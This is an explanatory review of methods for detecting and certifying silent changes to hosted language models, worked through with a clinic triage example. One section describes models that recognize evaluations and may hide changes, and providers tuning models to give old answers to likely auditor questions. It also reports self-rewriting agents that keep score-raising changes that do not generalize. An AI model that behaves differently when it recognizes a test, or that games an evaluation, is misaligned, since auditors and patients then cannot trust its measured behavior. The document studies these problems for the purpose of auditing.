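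*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only ordinary output, not log probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The check uses "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. A check then takes only five prompts sent three times each, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the best earlier method that used only output. Over 23 days, the check found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog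 confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to another.

This check works poorly on models that hide their reasoning, because the first visible word comes after a long stretch of hidden text. It failed on two such services. It would probably also work poorly on Claude Opus 5.5, where customers can no longer turn reasoning off. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares a service with a copy of the model that the auditor runs, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a copy of their closed models.

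### Why a detected change is not yet a harm

These checks are sensitive to any change, so an alarm means very little by itself. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored services by sending the same 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 their system raised an alarm about Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier. The alarm gave integrators a reason to investigate, but did not yet show that users were worse off.

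Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger distance means worse performance. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs of services were far apart even though both failed nearly every problem, because they failed in different ways.

A check can also miss a real change. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update, even if the weights stay the same. A filter that blocks more questions about poisons would not affect the response to the letter "x", so the cheapest check would miss a change that matters to the clinic.

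An integrator can therefore use a cheap check to decide when to investigate, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for log probabilities, but the investigation has to measure the behavior the integrator cares about.

### Betting on a change in behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for one chosen behavior. An imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the old and new models' answers can be told apart. The test works through a stream of prompts:

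1. Send the next prompt to both models.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, the score is a toxicity rating from Perspective API, an automated service.
3. Convert the scores with a small neural network, φ, which has learned from all the earlier scores to give higher numbers to the old model's scores than to the new model's. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the bettor's wealth by S = (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
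5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise, train φ on the new scores too and go back to step 1.

α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the bettor has to turn one dollar into twenty. Suppose ε is zero and φ gives 0.1 to the old model's score and −0.1 to the new model's. Then S is 1.2, and seventeen such prompts in a row would turn the dollar into about $22. If the two scores are swapped, S is 0.8 and the bettor loses money.

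An auditor who checks an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first alarm will get too many false alarms. This test allows constant checking because φ is fixed before the next scores arrive. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, φ(old score) − φ(new score) averages at most ε, so S averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The bettor then has no expected profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, however long the game goes on. The auditor can therefore stop at the first alarm or keep testing for as long as there are prompts.

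Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe answers and saved ten stages of each. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered stages of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. Results for the other two models were similar. When the test compared each original model with itself, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

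The researchers then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, and tested whether this changed their toxicity. They varied the tolerance ε from 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, to 0.076, its distance from a version trained to refuse less. At the strictest tolerance, the test flagged all five models in every run. The most toxic of the five, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and rewording sentences, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

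The tolerance is hard to interpret because a distance of 0.0038 doesn't correspond to any particular number of toxic answers. A tolerance is easier to set for a yes-or-no score such as the clinic's "urgent" field, where the distance is proportional to the change in the rate of "yes" answers.

The test needs answers from both models to the same prompts. After the provider retires the old version, the clinic has only the answers it saved, and the test ends when those run out. The test also needs a way to score answers automatically, which doesn't exist for some behaviors, such as deception. Richter and colleagues say that it isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered by one secret phrase.

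Another limit for the clinic is that the test compares the overall spread of scores, so it can't detect negative flips if the new version corrects just as many of the old one's mistakes.

Changes in rare failures also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the old version catches 98% of emergencies and the new one 97%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Even a bettor who knew the best bet from the start would need about 2,900 emergencies to reach $20, and the clinic has 1,000.

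Like a distance bound, the test counts improvements as changes. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya, a model built for many languages, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 samples because Aya translated better.

### Checking the measurement itself

If a test finds no change, an integrator needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by treating a behavioral test like a laboratory scale, which has to give the same reading for the same object and the right reading for a known weight.

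The test has three sets of questions. The first checks whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs, the second whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third has 35. Another AI model labels each answer as aligned or not, and Kaplan compares the share of aligned answers before and after a change.

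For the null test, every model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds was noise. On the self-interest questions, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 models and settings, which is what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge does. With 30 questions, the test can reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that almost always gives the aligned answer and a change of about 6 to 11 points in less consistent models.

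For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Of the two, only Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in aligned answers on the self-interest questions, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
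|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen's behavior with reasoning on showed almost no change until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced behavior that changed steadily as the harmful share grew. The pattern was the same on new medical questions, where the model trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off. The model's internal activity also changed steadily with the harmful share, so the model had learned the change, and reasoning kept most of it out of the answers.

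At 75% harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with repeated dots also seemed to help, though the effect was smaller and less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model was hiding bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. One possible explanation, which Kaplan hasn't tested, is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

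The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, with no provider updates, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. But it is enough to establish that a comparison covers a model together with its settings. With reasoning on, Kaplan could put the 75% model within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice. That statement was true, and it would have misled anyone who planned to turn reasoning off to save money. (Certifying that a new version is no worse also takes a different kind of test from one that looks for harm.)

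The clinic has a similar problem. Its move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowered the default effort from high to medium, so a comparison at high effort would not describe the assistant that patients use. The clinic should compare the versions at the settings it runs, and again at the lowest effort it might switch to if its bill gets too high. Reasoning can't be turned off on Opus 5.5, so the clinic can't repeat Kaplan's test with reasoning off, but there is also no risk of it turning reasoning off by accident.

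Kaplan's results also show that a single overall score can hide a change in one kind of behavior. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behavior, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Even fine-tuning on correct medical advice had a side effect, lowering Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, although Kaplan hadn't planned that comparison and treats it as exploratory.

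### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model answers test questions the way it answers real users. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. If a new version is better at spotting tests, it could look safer in a comparison without being any safer for patients.

Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test and not from a real user. Across the 30 self-interest questions, there was almost no relationship between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers drifted. If recognizing a test had shaped the results, the most test-like questions should have shown the least drift. The unmodified Qwen and the versions fine-tuned on medical advice mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to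 15% of questions. The figure reached 75% when Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers into the conversation first, and in that condition the answers didn't drift at all.

The check gives some reassurance about accidental drift, but little else. Nearly all the questions looked like tests, and Kaplan had no real user messages to compare them with, so the check couldn't show how the models behave on inputs that don't look like tests. Kaplan acknowledges that it also can't rule out a model deliberately hiding a change.

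A provider could cause the same problem. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes a model and then tunes it to give the old answers to questions auditors are likely to ask. Chauvin and colleagues consider a simpler trick, in which the provider recognizes monitoring requests and answers only those consistently. They think getting caught doing this would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would. Neither paper reports a case of a provider using either method.

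The best way to keep a test from being recognized is to use questions that look like ordinary traffic. A public benchmark is easy to spot, but the clinic has thousands of past patient messages. If it removes the names and sends a random sample through its normal system, with the usual system prompt and settings, the model and the provider will have little to distinguish these messages from the day's real ones.

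## Certifying that a new version is no worse

Suppose the clinic runs an old and a new version on its past messages and finds no significant drop in quality. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, explain why adopting the new version on this evidence would be a mistake. The test may have been too small or too noisy to detect a drop.

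The recommended check is a non-inferiority test, which accepts a new version only on positive evidence that it is not worse than the old one by more than the tolerance. With too little data, a clinic using this test would keep the old version.

### Three release rules

Let D be the true change in the average score, so a negative D means the new version is worse. D̂ is the change measured on a test set, σ is the standard error of that measurement, and ε is the tolerance. The multiplier z is 1.645, which sets the error rate at 5%.

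Zhang and colleagues compare three release rules using an example in which the new version is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and σ is 0.10. They calculate the chance of release under the two rules that use σ, and the chance under the point-estimate rule can be calculated from the same assumptions.

| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing this harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 6.7% |
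| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | 0.083% |

The no-detected-harm rule blocks an update only if even an optimistic estimate from the data is below the tolerance, while the non-inferiority rule allows an update only if a pessimistic estimate is above it.

Noise therefore makes an update more likely to pass the no-detected-harm rule. If the evaluator used a quarter of the data, σ would double, and the chance of releasing this update would rise from 56% to about 81%. Under the non-inferiority rule, the chance would stay below 1%. A provider using the no-detected-harm rule could get more updates approved by testing them less.

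### Checking many slices

An update can raise the average and still harm one group of users, so Zhang and colleagues test each slice separately. They simulated an update on 1, 8 or 32 slices, with 512 examples in each and a tolerance of 0.02. The new version was worse by 0.022 on one slice, just beyond the tolerance, and better by 0.08 on the others. They also simulated a harmless update that was better by 0.01 on every slice.

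| | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful update released, point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful update released, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful update released, non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmless update released, non-inferiority on every slice | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The no-detected-harm rule becomes more likely to miss real harm as slices are added. Someone who runs 32 tests for harm will normally make each one stricter to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, so each alarm needs stronger evidence.

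The harm in this simulation is only slightly beyond the tolerance, so releasing the update wouldn't matter much. But with 32 slices, the rule would also pass an update that drops by 0.046 on one slice, more than twice the tolerance, about half the time.

The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because the new version must pass on every slice. If it is much worse on messages about chest pain, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that slice, and it can't be released without passing, however well it does elsewhere. Statisticians call this kind of rule an intersection-union test.

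The drawback of requiring an update to pass all 32 tests is that harmless updates can fail. With 512 examples per slice, a harmless update passed all the tests only 24% of the time. With 2,048 examples per slice it nearly always passed, but that requires about 65,000 scored examples for one update.

### The release procedure

Zhang and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure:

1. Keep the exact old version. Before testing, fix the slices, the scores, the tolerances and the acceptable error rate.
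2. Use development data to choose one candidate, then freeze it.
3. Run the old version and the candidate on the same fresh examples, and compare them example by example.
4. Release the candidate only if every slice passes the non-inferiority test. Otherwise keep the old version and end the attempt.
5. Record the outcome, including failures, and use separate data to describe how well the released model performs.

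Both versions get the same examples because the same ones tend to be difficult for both, and comparing the results example by example removes that shared variation. In an artificial case that Zhang and colleagues built to illustrate this, this comparison made the estimate about 200 times less variable.

If a new version fails the test, the provider can always keep the old one in service, though this costs money, but an integrator can keep it only until the provider retires it. After that, the clinic has to choose between the new version, another provider and no assistant.

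The 5% limit applies to the chance that a harmful update passes the test, not to the share of released updates that are harmful. Suppose half of a provider's candidates are harmful, the test passes 5% of those, and it passes 24% of the harmless ones, as in the simulation with 32 slices. Then about 17% of released updates would be harmful. Larger test sets reduce this share because more of the harmless updates pass.

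### Testing many candidates

The guarantee covers one frozen candidate. A provider usually has many candidates, from different training runs or settings, and may be tempted to test them all and release whichever passes.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, with a true drop of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. When any candidate that passed the test at the 5% level could be released, a harmful one was released in 97.5% of trials, because each of the 100 had a small chance of passing by luck. Requiring each candidate to pass at the 0.05% level reduced the rate to 3.0%. The simulated candidates had independent errors, but real candidates from one provider resemble one another, so the rate at the 5% level would probably be lower in practice, though still well above 5%.

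Two solutions need less test data. The provider can choose the best candidate on development data and test only that one, or it can test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure.

Reusing a test set over time causes the same problem. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied AI agents, running on small Qwen models, that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep any change that raises their score on the same 40 math problems. In runs that contained one real improvement, 30% to 42% of the changes they kept brought no improvement on fresh problems, and 10% to 33% made the agent worse. In runs where no real improvement was available, the agents still kept 13 to 21 changes each.

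ZayxShawn replaced this rule with a betting test like the one Richter and colleagues use to detect changes in behavior. The test counts only problems that one version solves and the other doesn't. Each win for the new version multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The agent keeps the change if the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. In the runs with one real improvement, the agents using this test kept only that improvement. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a long enough run would still accept some bad changes.

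A provider can make the same mistake without a self-improving agent. If engineers keep adjusting a failed update and retesting it on the same examples until it passes, the final pass is much weaker evidence than passing a single test at the 5% level.

### How many cases it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, with one slice for each digit. The procedure kept the old version in all ten runs. In five of these, further training covered all ten digits, and the procedure rejected the proposed updates even though they averaged 95.4% accuracy, against 94.8% for the old versions.

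The problem was the amount of data. The test used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. It subtracts a margin from the measured change:

margin = √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

With α = 0.05 and about 36 examples per digit, the margin was 0.408. The tolerance was 0.03, so an update had to beat the old version's accuracy by about 0.378 on every digit. The old versions were right more than 90% of the time, so even a perfect model could not have passed. If the two versions had scored the same, passing would have required about 6,658 examples per digit.

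The clinic can do the same calculation. On its 1,000 past emergencies, the new version caught 17 that the old one missed and missed 12 that the old one caught. The estimated change is therefore +0.005. Only 29 cases count toward the standard error, because the versions agree on the rest:

σ = √((0.029 − 0.005²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0054

With a tolerance of 0.01, the clinic needs the lower bound on the change to be above −0.01. The result depends on the method:

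| Method | Lower bound on the change | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.004 | Yes |
| Exact limits on gains and losses, each at 2.5% | −0.011 | Narrowly fails |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −0.072 | No |

The normal approximation is 0.005 − 1.645 × 0.0054. It assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, which is reasonable here but not guaranteed with only 29 informative cases. Hoeffding's margin is about 0.077, because it allows for the versions disagreeing on every message. To pass under Hoeffding with the same measured change, the clinic would need about 26,600 emergencies.

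Few clinics could collect 26,600 emergencies. A clinic that gets 400 routine messages a day, with emergencies making up 5% of its traffic, sees about 21 emergencies a day and would need three and a half years. With the exact method, 2,000 emergencies in the same proportions would give a lower bound of about −0.006, which passes, and the clinic could collect those in about three months. That is still longer than the sixty days between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

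### Rare and severe harms

The most worrying failures may never appear in a test. If a model fails at a rate p and the clinic tests it on n cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the clinic sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, warns that finding no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. For the clinic, 60 messages about chest pain with no new mistakes would rule out only rates of new mistakes above about 5%. It would take about 300 such messages to rule out rates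 above 1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks, which are sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful output | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Chance that 2,100 prompts find none | Prompts needed to bring this chance below 5% |
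|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has 25 versions and their results have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

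An update makes the problem harder because the provider has to compare two rates. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per version even to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow the new version to cause it about a thousand times as often. A useful promise about such a harm needs a tolerance about as small as the rate itself, which requires hundreds of thousands of test cases.

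A harm with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day in a service that handles a million requests a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They also found that testing each request once can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once at its most predictable setting. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

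Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities of harmful answers with fewer samples by altering the model's internal activations to make those answers more common. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer sampled from the altered model by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

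A provider could use this method to compare two versions on a list of dangerous requests. The clinic couldn't, because the method requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer. They use the growth of the highest probabilities to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries. The forecast could warn a provider that a new version is riskier, but it is weaker than a certificate because it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range.

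### Labeling only the disagreements

Human labels are often the most expensive part of a test. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method called DISCERN that avoids labeling most cases. If the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. Labels are needed only for cases where the versions disagree, and these can be found without labels.

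DISCERN runs both versions on the same traffic and works in two stages:

1. It estimates how often the versions disagree. If the upper limit on that rate is below the tolerance, it certifies the update without any labels.
2. Otherwise, it asks people to label a random sample of the disagreements, and continues until the evidence shows that the update is within the tolerance or that it is worse than the old version.

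For example, if two versions disagree on at most 0.6% of messages, the new version's error rate can't be more than 0.6 percentage points higher. The statistical limits remain valid no matter when the auditor stops, like those of the betting test.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on hundreds of pairs of models, mostly small classifiers built on existing networks. With a tolerance of 1%, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labeled cases. The harmless updates that disagreed with the old model too often to pass this way took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled randomly chosen cases. Within 5,000 cases, DISCERN detected 98.6% of updates that were worse by at least two points.

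The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether an update is harmful. Halving the rank of a classifier's weights to compress it lowered accuracy by a median of about 14 points, while storing the weights at lower precision, another routine compression method, changed almost nothing.

For the clinic, DISCERN has several limits:

- It works for the "urgent" field, which is either right or wrong. It doesn't cover the drafted replies, because their quality is a matter of judgment.
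- It assumes that each version gives one fixed answer to each input. A model that disagrees with itself on 3% of messages could not pass the free stage at a tolerance of 1%, even if nothing had changed.
- Its slices have to depend on the message alone. "Messages that mention chest pain" works, but "emergencies" does not, because a nurse has to decide which messages those are. The clinic could count missed emergencies per message instead. If emergencies make up 5% of messages, one point among emergencies is only 0.05 points overall, so the free stage would almost never be enough.
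- It has to choose which cases to label before anyone knows the outcome. If the clinic labels messages because patients complained about them, the estimate will be biased.

Balachandran tested language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that providers sell. The mathematics doesn't depend on model size, but the old and new versions of a larger model may disagree more often after a typical update, which would reduce the savings.

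DISCERN can also divide its 5% error allowance over an unlimited series of updates, so that the chance of ever issuing a false certificate stays below 5%. Correct certificates still let losses within the tolerance add up, so Balachandran overstates the result in describing it as ruling out bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each version with a fixed reference or limiting the total loss.

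### Using an AI judge to choose the labels

An AI judge can assess every answer cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes SOLD, a method that combines a judge with a small number of human labels. SOLD classifies an update as an improvement larger than the tolerance, a decline larger than the tolerance, or a negligible change.

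Each prompt has an outcome Y, which is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge predicts an average outcome m for every prompt, and μ is the mean of these predictions. SOLD draws one prompt at a time, gets a human label and computes

Z = μ + (Y − m) / r,

where r is how often the design draws that prompt compared with drawing at random. Dividing by r corrects for the uneven sampling, so the average of Z is the true change even if the judge is wrong. Four betting tests share these numbers, and SOLD declares a result when the relevant tests reach a wealth of 2/α. At α = 0.05 that is 40. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, whenever the labeling stops.

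Most of the reduction in labeling comes from choosing which prompts to label. A common method labels each prompt with a probability r proportional to the judge's uncertainty, so it seldom checks a prompt where the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right. But if the judge is wrong, the true outcome could be −1, almost 2 below the prediction, and dividing the error by a small r would make it very large. The bettor has to keep every bet small in case this happens, so evidence builds up slowly. SOLD therefore labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

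Zhou and colleagues replayed SOLD on existing data. DISCERN needed 2.59 times as many labels as SOLD on average on human-marked answers from five question-answering systems, and 6.65 times as many on multiple-choice questions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. No method made a wrong decision in any of these runs. The comparison probably understates DISCERN's efficiency, because Zhou and colleagues had it label every disagreement it drew. In Balachandran's own experiments, labeling only a sample roughly halved the number of labels.

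A bad judge makes SOLD slower but not less reliable. In simulations with a very overconfident judge, SOLD needed about twice as many labels unless it used the labels collected so far to adjust the judge's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues cite a result that using a judge to correct the estimate saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. To save more than that, the clinic would need a judge that recognizes emergencies better than its triage model does, and it might then prefer to use the judge for triage.

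The judge is also a model with versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI essay graders across five version changes. None passed an equivalence test fixed in advance, and a standard measure of scoring agreement clearly changed in four. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. For SOLD, a new judge mostly affects the number of labels, because people still decide which answers are right. But if the judge's rating is the score, as in an automatic check for toxic replies, changing the judge changes what the certificate measures.

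### What a certificate covers

These guarantees apply only to the scores, slices and traffic in the test. Zhang and colleagues say that theirs doesn't cover individual answers, slices nobody thought of, or later changes in the inputs. SOLD is narrower still, since its decision applies to a fixed pool of prompts and not to future messages.

Kaur explains that a model could behave perfectly on every kind of prompt in a test and fail on nearly everything else. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on how often the model could fail in use, unless there is some reason to think the test prompts resemble real traffic. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user questions and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real questions. Those questions came mostly from ordinary users, however, and the benchmarks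 may be closer to what attackers send.

Traffic can also change during a test. A clinic, for example, could see a sudden burst of unusual inputs in flu season. When Balachandran simulated such bursts, DISCERN's 95% limits missed the true value in 15.9% of runs. In a variant that restarts the calculation every 2,000 cases, the limits missed it in 6.5% of those stretches.

A provider could therefore truthfully certify something like this: "On these twelve slices of November traffic, at medium effort, failures on this score rose by less than one percentage point, according to a test that an update with a larger increase would pass at most 5% of the time." This would cover the clinic's system prompt, patients and "urgent" field only if the provider had included them. The clinic has the messages and nurses it needs to run its own test, but it has to run it while the old version is still in service.

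## Keeping an update's effects inside a declared scope

A non-inferiority test can establish that a new version is no worse on the messages tested, but it doesn't show where the new version behaves differently. Suppose the provider retrains the triage model to flag allergic reactions more reliably. The clinic would like to know that the update changed only decisions about allergic reactions, much as a "modifies" clause limits what an ordinary program may change. Staff could then recheck only the allergy messages.

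Measuring how much changed overall can't support this promise. If 8% of messages concern allergies and the update changes the decision on a quarter of them, it changes 2% of all decisions even if no other decision changes. A test with a 1% limit would reject the update because of its intended changes. A 5% limit would accept it, but would also accept an update that changed another 3% of the decisions about strokes, burns and everything else. DISCERN's label-free stage has this problem, because it passes only updates that rarely disagree with the old version.

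Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measure only the changes that the developer didn't announce. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down the declared scope, the region of inputs on which the update will change behavior. The description can be a rule, a sentence that a fixed AI judge applies to each input, or a score with a fixed threshold.
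2. The developer publishes a hash of the description, which is a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the code, and any edit to the text would change it.
3. The developer trains the update.
4. An auditor runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and counts the decisions that differ outside the scope.

Leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the decision changes:

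leakage = P(new decision ≠ old decision | the input is outside the declared scope).

Without the hash, a developer could wait to see which decisions changed, draw the scope around them and report zero leakage. A developer could also declare a scope that covers everything, so a leakage figure means little unless it is reported with the share of traffic the scope covers.

A decision here is any output that a program can compare, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question or the clinic's "urgent" field. The auditor doesn't need nurses to say which answer is right. But leakage counts improvements outside the scope along with new mistakes, and it doesn't count changes in confidence that leave the model's most likely answer the same.

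### A certificate from unlabeled traffic

To certify that leakage is below a tolerance ε, the auditor can use a betting test like the one that Richter and colleagues use to detect changes in behavior. Here the bettor bets that leakage equals some value q below ε. For each input outside the scope, the auditor multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 − q)/(1 − ε) if the two decisions match, or q/ε if they differ.

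If the true leakage is ε or more, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so the auditor can again check after every message and issue the certificate when one dollar has become $20, with an error rate of 5%. Nobody knows the right q in advance, so Usama and Qadir bet half of the first dollar on zero leakage and spread the rest evenly over nine values between zero and ε.

With a tolerance of 2%, an update that leaks nothing passes after 172 messages, while one that leaks 1% needs about 1,070. Usama and Qadir also prove that no valid method could certify an update that leaks nothing with far fewer than 149 messages on average. Most of their results come from a second method, which keeps a running upper limit on leakage. It needs 451 messages when nothing leaks, but the auditor doesn't have to choose the tolerance in advance.

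Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who recalculated a standard confidence limit after every five messages and stopped as soon as the update passed. The auditor wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, when that error rate should have been 5%.

A model's disagreement with itself between runs limits how small the tolerance can be. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch size slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. When Usama and Qadir re-ran their two main models, unchanged, in different batches, 0.71% of decisions changed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor can't certify raw decisions to a tolerance below these rates.

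Adding the certified limits for a series of updates gives a limit on the total drift from the first version, outside all the declared scopes. This addresses the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues studied, but the total limit grows with each update. At 5% per update, it reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer guarantees anything.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested six open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news, and they took the most likely option letter as the model's decision. One update trained a model on 2,000 medical questions and another on 2,000 legal ones. A third taught it an office policy of filing science and technology news under business. Most updates used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning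 that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that these updates changed were inside the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of the medical decisions and 9.9% of the others, fourteen times the floor. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic, so about two thirds of the changes were in other subjects. Accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a label-based test of average accuracy would have shown a slight improvement.

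The policy update spread furthest. It did what the developer wanted, but it also changed 21.8% of out-of-scope decisions for Qwen and 30.5% for Llama, which a test on news articles alone would have missed. The training examples always listed the news categories in the same order, with business as option C, and the models learned to favor the letter C. More than 80% of the out-of-scope changes were switches to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the share of out-of-scope decisions that changed fell to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama.

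Larger models did not reliably leak less. In Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, the medical update leaked about 7% and the policy update about 14%. Ten fine-tuned models published by others changed 6% to 14% of decisions. One of them, adapted for Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

Descriptions of an update's scope didn't help predict leakage, meaning which decisions outside the scope would change. An AI judge that estimated how well each question fit the scope did about as well as chance. A cheap pilot run of the same update predicted the changes well for seven of eight model-update combinations. But to keep leakage at 5% by declaring all the likely changes, the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of the traffic.

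### Training the new version to match the old one

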